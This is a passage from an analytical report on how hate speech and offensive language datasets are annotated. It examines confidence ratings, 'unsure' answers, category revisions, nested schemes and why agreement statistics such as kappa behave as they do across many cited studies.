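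Wu and colleagues present their method for objective tasks, in which each text has one true label, and their test sets contain only texts that annotators labelled confidently and without disagreement. This is a reasonable way to check whether doubtful training labels help a model learn the clear cases, but it can't show how the model would handle the post about the mayor, which the test set would exclude. Asking annotators for a second choice adds no information when the question is whether a text is offensive, because the second choice is always the other answer. Second choices could be useful in a scheme that separates hate speech from other offensive language.

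Averaging can also give a different label from a weighted vote. If low confidence converts to 0.6 and high confidence to 1, the post about the mayor is 40% offensive, because the three annotators contribute 0.6, 0.6 and 0. It would be labelled offensive only if low confidence converted to more than 0.75, whereas 0.6 was enough in the weighted vote.

The nearest evidence on offensive language comes from methods that use disagreement alone. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compares majority labels with soft labels and with a model that has a separate output for each annotator. Neither alternative raised accuracy on posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive, but the model with separate outputs was appropriately unsure about them. In a more general study, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), soft labels did lower a model's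 average confidence on items that divided people, from 0.73 to 0.61. Confidence ratings might therefore improve calibration on offensive language too, perhaps with fewer annotators per post, but the accuracy gains that Wu and colleagues found are less likely to carry over.

### Letting annotators answer "unsure"

A simpler option is to let annotators decline to choose. Li and Varshney (2017) give a theoretical argument for this in *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* They assume honest workers who can skip questions, and derive how much weight each worker's answers should get. The weight depends on how many questions the worker answered, not on coarse confidence ratings. In their simulations, ratings with four or even eight levels also gave poor estimates of workers' accuracy. They conclude that projects should let workers skip questions and not collect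 confidence ratings. This method again assumes that questions have correct answers, and in labelling offence it would give the most weight to annotators who never feel unsure enough to skip.

For *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 people from organisations concerned with hate speech, digital rights and online safety. Three of them judged whether each of 1,600 English, French and Greek tweets was hate speech, answering "Yes", "Unsure" or "No". To calculate Krippendorff's alpha, the researchers scored these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0. Alpha squares the differences on this scale, so a disagreement between "Yes" and "Unsure" counts a quarter as much as one between "Yes" and "No". Alpha was 0.54 for English, 0.74 for French and 0.65 for Greek.

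The researchers then used the same answers to build four gold standards and tested one detection system on each. The system combined a language model (Claude Sonnet 3.7) with a vocabulary of derogatory terms. The researchers' descriptions of the last two rules in the table don't match their figures, so this report gives the versions that do.

| Rule for the gold label | Hate speech: English | Hate speech: French | Hate speech: Greek | System's F1 on English |
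|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every tweet without three identical, definite answers | 43% | 52% | 32% | 0.93 |
| Follow the way the annotators lean | 50% | 54% | 38% | 0.90 |
| Hate speech only if all three say "Yes" | 27% | 43% | 21% | 0.62 |
| Hate speech unless all three say "No" | 64% | 60% | 55% | 0.87 |

Depending on the rule used to set the final label, between 27% and 64% of the English tweets count as hate speech, and the same system predictions score as either excellent or mediocre. Dropping the borderline tweets gave the highest score but removed about 37% of the English tweets. Annotators gave both "Yes" and "No" answers to 29% of the English tweets, so only about 8% were borderline just because an annotator was unsure.

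An "Unsure" answer also doesn't record which way the annotator leans. Under the second rule, a tweet with one "Yes" and two "Unsure" answers is labelled hate speech, so a single annotator decides the label. If the two doubtful annotators of the post about the mayor had been offered only "Yes", "Unsure" and "No", they might both have chosen "Unsure", and the third annotator's "No" would have become the gold label. *ToxiFrench* avoids this by offering "maybe yes" and "maybe no", which the project can still count as "yes" and "no".

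Scoring "Unsure" as 0.5 also assumes that the annotator is halfway between the two answers, which is wrong for someone who can't make sense of the comment. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026) treats such cases as a separate category. Its annotators could mark a comment's hatefulness as "unclassifiable", a label meant for spam and incomprehensible text, and about 6% of the 7,388 English and Danish comments received it. The best model trained to predict all three categories reached an F1 of 0.62 on unclassifiable comments, compared with 0.67 for hateful comments and 0.91 for the rest.

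Even with the third category, the researchers excluded 640 of the 5,839 English tweets (11%) because annotators split three ways. Some annotators may have used "unclassifiable" for comments they understood but could not decide about. Separate buttons for "I don't understand this" and "I can't decide" would distinguish the two cases, and only "I can't decide" would belong in the middle of a scale.

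## Does revising the categories over several rounds improve the labels?

Confidence ratings help a project choose between labels that annotators have already given. If annotators keep confusing two categories, the project can change the categories, as the InviTE team did after its first round. Agreement usually rises after such a change. But projects tend to test the new scheme with the same people who helped write it, and often on the same texts, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from the new categories.

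### The revision cycle

Researchers draft a scheme and run a pilot, in which several annotators independently apply it to a small sample. They then review the texts on which the annotators disagreed to find which categories they confused, revise the scheme and run another pilot. *Achieving Reliability*, a textbook chapter on coding texts, recommends repeating this until agreement is adequate.

If annotators keep confusing "offensive" and "abusive", researchers can merge the two categories when they don't need the distinction, or redefine them when they do, perhaps with a rule that abuse must have a target. They can also split a category that covers very different things or drop one that annotators rarely choose.

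Pilots are useful partly because other people read instructions in ways their writers didn't expect. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2022), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, asked crowdworkers to find images that would be hard to classify under the question "Is there a dog in this image?". One worker sent a chihuahua tagged "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the phrase can also mean a small breed. Another sent a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter.

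Most projects stop revising when agreement passes a threshold or the money runs out. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) recommends a kappa of at least 0.8 and says two rounds are usually enough. Many projects may never revise at all, since Wang and colleagues list only ten datasets, out of 135, whose creators held meetings to refine the guidelines.

A team that stops revising at the first good agreement score will tend to overstate how reliable its scheme is, because scores from small pilots vary by chance. Suppose a scheme has two equally common categories and a true kappa of 0.6. In nearly one in five pilots of 50 texts, two annotators will reach a kappa above 0.7 by luck. A team that runs four pilots has a 57% chance of seeing at least one such score, even if none of its revisions makes a difference. To avoid this, the team can label one more sample after the last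 revision and report that score, whatever it is.

Some disagreements remain however many pilots a team runs. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) expected only moderate agreement because their annotators had to work out the unstated premises of tweets about covid-19 and immigration. Alpha was 0.516, so a team that required 0.8 might never have finished piloting.

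It is harder to show that the remaining disagreements have nothing to do with the guidelines. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers revised their guidelines after a pilot of about 50 texts, and five annotators then labelled each text. All five chose different labels for only about 1% of texts, which the researchers take as evidence that the guidelines were clear. But when a guideline is vague, people usually waver between two neighbouring categories, so five different labels would be rare even then.

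### From seven kinds of abuse to four

Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, objected that earlier projects had chosen their categories without explaining why. They started with seven labels: offensive language, abusive language, hate speech, aggressive behaviour, cyberbullying, spam and normal. Some confusion was predictable because two of the definitions overlapped. Offensive language meant "profanity, strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language" intended to insult a target, and abusive language meant "any strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language using profanity".

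| Round | Tweets | Workers per tweet | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 5 | 7 |
| Second | 88 of the 300 | 10 to 20 | 7 |
| Validation | The same 300 | 5 | 4 |
| Final | 80,000 others | 5 | 4 |

Founta and colleagues drew a third of their 300 tweets from a group they had selected for strongly negative wording and at least one offensive term. In the first round, crowdworkers decided whether each tweet was normal, spam or inappropriate, and could choose several of five abuse labels for the inappropriate ones. Agreement looked good, but 68% of the answers were "normal" or "spam", so it was weak evidence of agreement on the abuse labels. For the second round, the researchers kept only the 88 tweets that workers had clearly found inappropriate. With more workers per tweet, it was clear that they rarely agreed on the kind of abuse.

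To find out which labels overlapped, Founta and colleagues listed the number of votes each tweet had received for each label and compared the lists in pairs. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two labels' votes are spread over the tweets in the same proportions and 0 if no tweet has votes for both. They also calculated three correlation coefficients, which show whether tweets with unusually many votes for one label also have unusually many for the other. Pearson's coefficient uses the vote counts, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only the order in which the counts rank the tweets. Finally, they checked which labels appeared together on tweets with high, medium and low agreement. These are some of the second-round figures:

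| Pair of labels | Cosine similarity | Pearson | Spearman | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive, abusive | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.41 | Merge |
| Abusive, hateful | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.12 | Keep apart |
| Offensive, hateful | 0.54 | −0.08 | −0.13 | Keep apart |
| Offensive, aggressive | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.25 | Merge |
| Abusive, aggressive | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.27 | Merge |

They dropped cyberbullying because workers rarely chose it and because it usually means repeated behaviour, which a single tweet can't show. They merged offensive, abusive and aggressive into one label, tried all three names for it with similar results, and settled on "abusive". They kept hate speech separate because its votes did not correlate significantly with those for any other label, and because its definition specifies which groups can be targets.

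The statistics alone would not have led to merging "aggressive" with "abusive" while keeping "hateful" separate. By cosine similarity, "hateful" was closer to "abusive" than "aggressive" was. Cosine similarity tends to be high for any two popular labels, which is a reason to prefer the correlations, but Pearson's coefficient did not favour merging "aggressive" in this round either. Support for the merger comes from the rank correlations and from the first round, where "abusive" and "aggressive" correlated significantly on all three coefficients. Keeping hate speech separate was sensible, but it depended partly on the researchers' view of which distinction mattered.

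In the validation round, at least four of the five workers agreed on almost 70% of the 300 tweets. Founta and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the simpler task. On the 80,000 new tweets, the figure fell to 55.9%. The two samples contained different proportions of abusive tweets and spam, so the drop doesn't prove that the scheme worked worse on new material. Still, the later figure is the better guide to how well the scheme works, because the researchers had used the 300 tweets to choose the labels. If workers had answered at random in the final proportions (59% normal, 22.5% spam, 11% abusive and 7.5% hateful), at least four of five would have agreed on about a third of the tweets.

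The researchers already had the data to separate the effect of merging categories from any gain in clarity. They could have counted each first-round vote for "offensive", "abusive" or "aggressive" as a vote for one combined label, then compared agreement on the 300 tweets with agreement in the validation round. If the two figures had been equal, the new scheme would have achieved no more than merging the old labels after annotation.

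Awal, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets*, later checked the final labels in a version of the dataset with 99,999 tweets. They trained five classifiers and, for each tweet that at least three got wrong, found the most similar tweet in the dataset. The misclassified tweets included 3,112 of the 4,965 hateful ones. The most similar tweet was labelled abusive for half of these 3,112 and hateful for only 12%. This is at best suggestive evidence of inconsistent labelling, because hateful tweets are rare and similarly worded tweets can differ in meaning.

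The retweets, which made up more than 10% of the tweets, are stronger evidence. Awal and colleagues found that most of them had inconsistent labels. For example, one copy of a tweet about hiring trans actors for trans roles was labelled "hate" and another "normal". Even after three rounds of work on the categories, two groups of five workers could give the same text different majority labels.

### Discussing the hard cases

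Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty (2026), in *Counter with Evidence!*, changed the rules but kept the categories, and reached much higher annotator agreement. They were building a dataset for counterspeech (replies that challenge hate speech) and wanted to sort 4,784 hateful posts into misinformation, stereotypes, conspiracy theories, dehumanising language and non-factual hate such as expressions of disgust.

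Six annotators first labelled 500 posts independently. Nath and colleagues report "substantial disagreement" at this stage but give no score. The annotators had trouble telling stereotypes from misinformation, and dehumanising language from harsh criticism. They discussed the disputed posts, turned their decisions into guidelines and revised their labels. Agreement on the 500 posts was then above 0.9, which was to be expected because the annotators had already discussed the posts they disagreed on.

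Under one of the new rules, a stereotype containing a checkable false statistic counts as misinformation. When a post fits several categories, another rule gives priority to dehumanising language, then conspiracy theories, misinformation, stereotypes and non-factual hate. "Refugees are parasites who commit half of all crimes" would therefore be labelled dehumanising. Annotators can all agree on that label, but it doesn't show that the post also makes a false claim.

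Agreement on the remaining posts is more informative. Nath and colleagues report about 0.915, which they call Cohen's kappa in one place and a percentage in another. It is probably raw agreement, because every published score for a pair of annotators is a multiple of 0.002, as raw agreement on 500 posts would be. In that case, kappa would be about 0.89, which is still very high. The rules clearly worked for these six people on new posts, but the task was easier than most because all the posts were already known to be hateful and the team had kept only those that clearly expressed harmful intent.

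*X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate speech benchmark, reports a similar rise. Its annotators marked the words that made a post hateful, with initial agreement of 61–80%. Agreement rose when they annotated the dataset again after extra guidance sessions. The researchers credit the repeated refinement, but practice and memory of the posts would also have helped.

In *Definition of Prescriptive Annotation Guidelines for Language-Agnostic Subjectivity Detection* (2023), Ruggeri, Antici and colleagues had six annotators label sentences from English and Italian news as subjective or objective, to help with fact-checking. Average kappa was 0.39 in the first pilot and 0.53 in the second, which used new articles and revised criteria. But the 0.53 matches the score of only three annotators, who saw the sentences in random order, as everyone had in the first pilot. The other three read the sentences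 in their original order and reached 0.38. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that annotators should not see the context, but the revised criteria may also have suited one group better than the other.

In *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation*, Ziegenbein, Lange and colleagues (2023) cut their dimensions of inappropriate language in online arguments from 18 to 14. Eight hired native English speakers and two of the researchers each labelled 100 arguments with the first version. The researchers then merged four emotional tricks (appeals to popularity, pity and threats, and personal attacks) into one dimension, "emotional deception", and made other changes. For the full set of 2,191 arguments, they kept the three hired annotators whose labels correlated best with the experts'.

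The final alpha was .45 for whether an argument was inappropriate at all, .36 for emotional deception, and only .11 for "missing openness", an unwillingness to consider opposing arguments. Ziegenbein and colleagues give no scores for the first version, so the effect of the revision is unknown. Even with those scores, the effect would be hard to isolate, because choosing annotators who match the experts should raise agreement under any scheme. The researchers also take it as a sign of completeness that annotators marked only 32 arguments with "reason unclassified". However, they found that annotators had chosen this label when they could not decide between the other dimensions, which suggests that some of the 14 dimensions still overlap.

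### Relabelling only the worst texts

When a project re-annotates the texts that caused the most disagreement, agreement on them will probably rise whether or not the scheme has improved. The Estonian subjectivity dataset, which isn't about offensive language, shows how large this effect can be. Gailit and colleagues had two annotators rescore 250 texts. They chose 220 of these because one of the three original scores was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. The remaining 30, which had small or moderate differences, were included for comparison. The annotators did not know that most of the texts had caused large disagreements.

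On the worst texts, the correlation between these two annotators rose from 0.148 to 0.678, although Gailit and colleagues had not changed the scale. This was close to the 0.627 that the same two had originally reached on the full set of 1,000 texts.

Part of any score is due to chance, because it depends on the annotator's mood, attention and the text they read before. Very large differences between two annotators tend to occur when chance has moved their scores in opposite directions. These differences tend to shrink when the annotators score the same texts again, an effect called regression to the mean.

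Suppose two annotators label 1,000 posts and disagree on 100. They label those 100 again, and each repeats their earlier answer three times out of four, roughly as people did in the experiments by Abercrombie and colleagues. They now agree on the 37 or 38 posts where exactly one of them changes their answer, so overall agreement rises from 90% to almost 94%. If they had also relabelled the other 900 posts and each had changed only 2% of those answers, about 35 new disagreements would have cancelled nearly all of the gain.

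Regression to the mean may not explain all of the Estonian improvement. The two annotators' new scores on the 250 texts correlated at 0.678 with each other, but at 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier scores. Perhaps scoring an unusual batch in the same weeks affected them in similar ways. Their agreement didn't extend to a fourth annotator, who scored the whole dataset later and whose scores on these texts correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.40.

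### Three objections to revision

A small team may agree because its members have learned one another's habits. After weeks of arguing about hard posts, six people can often guess what the others will say, and a newcomer with the same written guidelines could not. Artstein and Poesio argue that if annotators are consistent, we can infer that they understand the guidelines similarly, but that understanding may have come from the meetings and not from the document. The usual reply is that discussion does no harm as long as the team writes its decisions down. For analysing how sentences connect, Spooren and Degand's *Coding coherence relations* suggests double coding, with discussion of the disagreements and explicit coding decisions. Written rules can work without meetings, as they did for the crowdworkers in the Röttger experiment. A team can test whether its own rules do by giving them to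 people who weren't at the meetings.

Repeated revision can also produce rules that no research question justifies, because each pilot turns up new hard cases and each case gets a rule. Annotators then end up agreeing about distinctions nobody wanted to study. More rules don't necessarily make the labels more accurate either. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), a language model labelled ten documents under guidelines that went through four rounds. The first revision cut one type of mistake from seven cases to one, but revisions also caused new false positives.

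A rule can seem odd and still have a purpose. Ruggeri and colleagues label "He looked like he was on the verge of crying" as objective, although it reports the writer's impression, because a fact-checker could neither verify it nor rewrite it more objectively. That rule makes sense for fact-checking but would be bad for a study of journalists' style. If nobody on a project can explain what a new rule is for, it is better to leave the case unresolved and record the annotators' disagreement.

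The third objection is that merging categories removes the distinction in dispute. In the final scheme by Founta and colleagues, vulgar exclamations and violent aggression towards a person can both be "abusive", so the labels are useless for studying aggression. One defence of merging is that workers could not draw the line consistently, and publishing seven labels would have suggested more precision than the data had. A project can also publish the detailed votes alongside the merged label.

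### What a fair test would look like

To find out whether a revision has improved a scheme, a project needs new annotators and new texts. ATLAS.ti's *Inter-coder Agreement (ICA)*, part of a manual for text analysis software, advises testing with people who are independent of whoever built the scheme. The texts should be drawn at random from the same source so that easy ones are included. The project should assign the annotators at random to the old or the new scheme, with equal training and the same screen layout. It should use several groups for each scheme because two small teams can differ by chance.

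If the revision merged categories, the researchers should convert the old labels to the new ones before comparing agreement. Otherwise the comparison unfairly favours the scheme with fewer categories. In a prescriptive project, researchers can also check both sets of labels against answers that the project's experts fixed beforehand, since annotators can agree on a wrong label.

Pradhan and colleagues came closest to testing this, using images of dogs. They wrote six labelling tasks with ambiguous questions. "Is there a toy dog in this image?", for instance, could refer to small breeds or children's toys. Different workers labelled the images with the original instructions, with randomly chosen examples, or with ambiguous cases that other workers had found and the researchers had decided how to label. Average accuracy across the six tasks was 72% with the original instructions, 78% with random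 examples and 89% with short tags naming the ambiguous cases.

Workers could apply the clarifications to related cases. In a task where the researchers wanted real dogs and similar animals, the tags excluded robot dogs and did not mention stuffed toys, yet accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22% to 100%. But accuracy fell from 89% to 80% on other kinds of ambiguous image that the instructions did not cover, so clarifying some borderline cases may have misled people about others. The test also slightly favoured the clarifications, because the researchers built the image set partly from the ambiguous cases that workers had found.

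| Material | New annotators | New texts | Both schemes compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive tweets (7 to 4 labels) | Not reported | Same 300, then 80,000 new | One after the other, on the same 300 |
| Kinds of hate speech | No | Yes, after the pilot | No |
| Words that make a post hateful | No | No | No |
| Inappropriate arguments (18 to 14) | No | Yes, apart from 100 | No |
| Subjective news sentences | No | Yes | No |
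| Images of dogs | Yes | Yes, with known kinds of ambiguity | Yes |

None of the revisions of offensive language categories meets all three conditions. The Röttger experiment and the Maltese pilot used separate groups, but they compared two ways of asking the question rather than a scheme before and after revision.

### Settling the criteria in advance

A project that starts with a vague definition and relies on pilots to repair it leaves important choices to whichever disputes happen to come up. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, propose making five choices at the start, according to what the labels are for:

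1. Which groups can be targets? Language can define a protected group under Belgian criminal law but not under Dutch law.
2. Do attacks on a socially dominant group count, and if so, only the severe ones?
3. Does it matter who is speaking, for example a politician or a member of the group?
4. What must connect the attack to the group: a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur? "They should lock you up!" is not hate speech by itself, but it becomes hate speech if the writer adds a slur against a group.
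5. Which possible consequences count, from insult and discrimination to hatred and violence?

The label for the sentence about refugees living off "our money" depends largely on the last choice. A project that supports prosecutors might count only incitement to hatred or violence, while a platform that wants comfortable discussion might include insults to groups. Both could settle the case without a pilot and explain their rule.

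Khurana and colleagues applied the criteria to 20 English datasets. None took the speaker into account, and two did not specify target groups. Researchers can also leave a criterion open deliberately to learn where people draw the line. Khurana and colleagues did not test whether their criteria make annotators agree more, and they accept that some subjectivity will remain. For example, "Throw tomatoes at them!" and "Gun them down!" both call for violence, and annotators cannot tell from a definition that mentions violence how much is enough. A pilot would still help find such cases, and the purpose of the labels would then determine where to draw the line.

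## Do finer categories always lower agreement?

Workers agreed more often after Founta and colleagues merged three kinds of abuse into one. Splitting a category usually lowers raw agreement, and cannot raise it if each fine category lies wholly inside a coarse one, because two annotators who chose different coarse labels must also have chosen different fine ones. Kappa can still go up, because it also depends on how often the annotators would agree by chance, and splitting a category makes chance agreement rarer.

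### Two hundred posts

Suppose two annotators label 200 posts as "hate", "offensive" or "none".

| | Second annotator: none | Second annotator: hate | Second annotator: offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: none | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| First annotator: hate | 5 | 40 | 0 |
| First annotator: offensive | 5 | 0 | 40 |

The annotators agree on 180 of 200 posts, or 90%. If the researchers merge "hate" and "offensive" into one label, agreement stays at 90% because the annotators never confused the two. But chance agreement rises from 40.4% to 50.5% because there are only two labels to choose from. Kappa therefore falls from 0.83 with three labels to 0.80 with two.

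The reason is clearer if kappa is written in the same form as Krippendorff's alpha, as 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreements to those expected by chance. Kappa is then 1 − 20/99 with two labels and 1 − 20/119 with three. The denominator rises because chance would split the annotators between "hate" and "offensive" on about 20 posts, but the numerator stays the same because they never split that way.

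Real annotators would sometimes confuse the two labels. If they did so on four of the 80 posts that both found objectionable, kappa with three labels would fall to 0.80, the same as with two. With ten such posts, it would be 0.75. In general, a new distinction raises kappa only if the ratio of observed to chance disagreement is lower for it than for the old distinction. This is easier when the old distinction was unreliable. If kappa was 0.40 with the coarse labels, it will rise as long as annotators disagree over the new distinction less than 60% as often as they would by chance.

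Spliethoff and colleagues remark that agreement on type and target cannot exceed agreement on invective. This is therefore true only of raw agreement. Kappa can rise at a finer level, although it fell at each level of the Tudor corpus.

Even for raw agreement, the limit applies only when annotators choose one label from a nested list, not when they answer a separate yes-or-no question for each category. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)*, Kaur, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had four native speakers judge whether each of 158 half-minute stretches of Punjabi songs was toxic and, if so, tick any of eight categories that applied. Fleiss' kappa was 0.65 for toxicity, but 0.84 for profanity and 0.75 for drug references. Two annotators who disagree about whether a verse glorifying a gunfight is toxic can still agree that it contains no swearing. Profanity is also easy to recognise, whereas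 "toxic" requires a judgement about harm. However, kappa for gang references was only 0.50.

### Nested schemes in practice

*COLD* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents a Chinese dataset of comments about race, gender and region. Three annotators labelled each of the 5,323 comments in its test set. Offensive comments are split into attacks on individuals and attacks on groups, and non-offensive comments into those that oppose prejudice and the rest. Fleiss' kappa was 0.819 for labelling comments as offensive or non-offensive and 0.757 for the four finer categories.

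Estimates based on the published category sizes put chance agreement at about 52% with two labels and 36% with four, a drop of 16 points. By the rule above, kappa would have stayed level if raw agreement had dropped by about 3 points. Raw agreement dropped by an estimated 7 points, from roughly 91% to 85%. The annotators told the subcategories apart much better than chance, but less well than they told offensive comments from inoffensive ones.

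Merging labels after annotation gives the cleanest comparison, because the annotators, texts and answers stay the same. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) does this for the related task of deciding whether a statement in a hateful post is worth fact-checking. Three annotators labelled statements as not factual, factual but unimportant, or worth checking. Merging the first two labels raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.537 to 0.570 and raised kappa for all three pairs of annotators. The gain was small, so most of the disagreement was about what is worth checking rather than the distinction between the merged labels.

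Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante (2026), in *MexHat*, report higher agreement on finer labels. Sixteen annotators labelled one-minute clips from Mexican YouTube videos, two to a clip. They marked each clip as no negative content, offensive content or hate speech, and anyone who chose hate speech also picked one of three groups: racism and xenophobia, sexism and attacks on LGBTQ+ people, or other hate. Kappa was 0.416 for the three main labels and 0.514 for the finer ones.

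Splitting the hate speech category can't explain a rise that large. Only 202 of the 1,378 clips ended up as hate speech, so dividing them into three groups hardly changes chance agreement. Even if annotators had always agreed on the group, an ordinary kappa would have risen only to about 0.43. Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante say they used a "linear" kappa, which usually means that disagreements count more the further apart two labels are in a list. If so, a disagreement between "no negative content" and "offensive", the most common kind in this dataset, counts as half of a full disagreement on the three-label list but only a quarter on the five-label list, which alone could raise the score. The score for the finer categories may also cover only the clips that both annotators called hate speech. Either way, MexHat is weak evidence that finer categories raise agreement.

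The 466 clips on which the two annotators disagreed (34%) are more informative than either kappa. Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante gave each of these clips the more serious of its two labels, so that every category would have enough examples. A clip therefore counted as hate speech if either annotator labelled it that way.

### Why rare categories score badly

Finer schemes produce smaller categories, which tend to have low kappas even when annotators are equally careful with every category. Suppose annotators make mistakes independently, and each recognises 90% of the posts that belong in a category and wrongly adds 1% of the posts that don't.

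| Posts out of 1,000 that belong in the category | Posts each annotator marks | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 366 | 0.82 |
| 20 | about 28 | 0.57 |
| 5 | about 14 | 0.28 |

In the bottom row, about ten of the 14 posts that each annotator marks are mistakes, and the two annotators seldom make the same mistake. The annotators are no less careful than before, but far more posts fall outside the category than inside it, so even a 1% error rate produces more mistakes than correct marks.

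For a rare category, kappa is close to the chance that a second annotator marks a post that the first has marked. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* also had annotators mark tweets that were scams or had adult content. Raw agreement was above 97% for both, but the average kappa across eight languages was 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. When one annotator marked a tweet as a scam, another did so only about a quarter of the time. Rarity can't fully explain the low kappa for scams, because adult content is also rare, and the study notes that scams are harder to label consistently. A rare category can still have a high kappa if it is clearly defined.

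When a category is extremely rare, its kappa may depend on a single annotation. In the Punjabi songs, the kappa for casteism (insults or claims of superiority based on caste) was −0.0016. Kaur and colleagues put this down to very few positive examples. It is exactly the value that results if one of the four annotators marked one of the 158 stretches and the other three marked none. The table shows what kappa would have been if more annotators had marked the same stretch.

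| Annotators who marked the stretch as casteist | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| None | Cannot be calculated |
| One | −0.0016 |
| Two | 0.33 |
| Three | 0.67 |
| All four | 1.00 |

The top row applies to the religious category, which nobody used in the shared sample. These scores show almost nothing about whether Punjabi speakers agree on what casteism is. The project would need a sample with more casteist content to find out.

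How much a rare category affects a scheme's overall agreement score depends on how the project calculates that score. Overall Fleiss' kappa is a weighted average of the kappas for each category, and a category that covers 1% of the labels has about a twenty-fifth of the weight of one that covers half. A project can therefore report a good overall kappa even when the labels for one of its rare categories are close to useless. If the project takes a simple average of the category scores instead, a rare category counts as much as a common one.

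A fine category can have low agreement because it is hard to judge, and not only because it is rare. In *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026), a study of sexism in social media videos, two teams labelled the newest videos as sexist or not with Fleiss' kappas of 0.81 and 0.67. Among the types of non-sexist video, they agreed best on counter-speech, which argues against sexism, but its kappa was only 0.39, down from 0.55 on an earlier batch. To recognise counter-speech, an annotator has to work out what the speaker intends, and short clips give little evidence of that.

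### Seventeen kinds of offence

In *Annotation Scheme and Evaluation*, Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk, Žitnik and colleagues (2023) tested a much finer scheme, with 17 categories on four levels, because they wanted a more linguistically sound description of offence than existing datasets offered. Nine unpaid volunteers, most of them with a background in linguistics, marked offensive passages in English texts from existing datasets. For each passage they chose a main category, such as "insulting", "abusive", "slur" or "hate speech", and up to three "aspects", such as "racist", "vulgar" or "hostile". They also recorded the target, whether the offence was explicit and whether the language was figurative. The agreement scores cover 1,264 sentences that two people annotated.

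| What annotators recorded | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Explicit or implicit | 0.487 |
| Target (two questions) | 0.444 and 0.432 |
| Main category | 0.322 |
| First, second and third aspect | 0.291, 0.260 and 0.182 |
| Type of figurative language | 0.188 |

Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk and colleagues conclude that none of these scores was high enough to compile a usable corpus. The three most common mismatches in the main category were "insulting" against "offensive" (51 sentences), "abusive" against "offensive" (29) and "offensive" against "slur" (21). "Offensive" appears in all three, probably because the scheme lists it alongside its own subcategories. An insult is by definition offensive, so an annotator who chose the general term and one who chose the specific term could both be right. A scheme that offers a category and its subcategories as separate answers will produce disagreements between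 people who see the text the same way.

Afterwards, the volunteers rated how hard it had been to tell each pair of labels apart, from 1 (very easy) to 9 (not at all easy). "Offensive" and "abusive" scored 7.5, "offensive" and "insulting" 7.2, and "abusive" and "insulting" 6.9. The hardest pair of aspects, "hostile" and "hateful", scored 5.4. The volunteers found aspects easier to distinguish than categories, but they agreed less on aspects. This may be partly because they had to rank the aspects. Two annotators who ranked "racist" and "vulgar" in opposite orders would disagree twice despite having chosen the same two labels.

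The number of categories wasn't the only problem, since kappa was below 0.5 even for whether an offence was explicit. Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk and colleagues suspect that the guidelines were imprecise, that communication was poor and that some volunteers were not fully committed. Annotators also decided for themselves which passages to mark, so they could not agree on how to label a sentence that only one of them had marked. The two volunteers who agreed best with the project's curators reached 0.71 and 0.75 on the main category. These scores probably overstate how reliable the scheme is, because the curators had written the instructions and checked documents that the volunteers had already annotated.

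The researchers proposed keeping "offensive" as the opening question and putting "insulting" and "abusive" on the same level, so that annotators would consider the kind of offence only after answering yes to it. Members of the same research network then drew up a simplified taxonomy with seven questions. *LLOD schema for Simplified Offensive Language Taxonomy in multilingual detection and applications* describes a second round of annotation with this taxonomy, carried out in English, Czech, Lithuanian and Polish between March and May 2023, and reports acceptable agreement.

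The Czech texts are comments from the discussion forums of national newspapers and news platforms. *Offensive language in media discussion forums* (Dontcheva-Navratilova and Povolná, 2023) also analyses this corpus. Agreement on these texts varied greatly between questions.

| Question in the simplified scheme | Agreement on the Czech texts |
|---|---|
| Is a target present? | 0.93 |
| Is the target an individual or a group? | 0.89 |
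| Is the language vulgar? | 0.85 |
| Hate speech or insult? | 0.74 |
| Does it discredit someone, for example as a liar? | 0.74 |
| Is it a threat? | 0.11 |
| Property attacked, such as race or age (three scores) | 0.70, 0.52 and 0 |
| Type of figurative language (three scores) | 0.61, 0.53 and 0 |

These scores are mostly far higher than those of the original scheme, but the language, texts and annotators also differed, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the simpler scheme. The list also has no score for the first question, whether a comment is offensive, on which every later answer depends. The two zeros seem to belong to optional third choices, which annotators may have rarely used. The 0.11 for threats could have the same cause, or annotators may have been confused, because the scheme defines a threat as something that induces fear, which a reader can only guess at. Dontcheva-Navratilova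 and Povolná warn that annotation without context may lead to misinterpretation. Threats are an obvious example, since "We know where you live" could be meant to frighten someone or be part of a neighbour's offer of a lift.

### Several small questions instead of one large one

The Maltese pilot for *Annotating for Hate Speech* gives an idea of why guided questions led to higher agreement than a direct yes or no. Each group of 12 people labelled the same 15 newspaper comments. Those in the guided group never had to decide whether anything was hate speech, and instead answered these questions:

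1. Is the attitude positive, negative or neutral?
2. If it is negative, does it target an individual or a group, and if an individual, is that because of the group they belong to? Which group is it?
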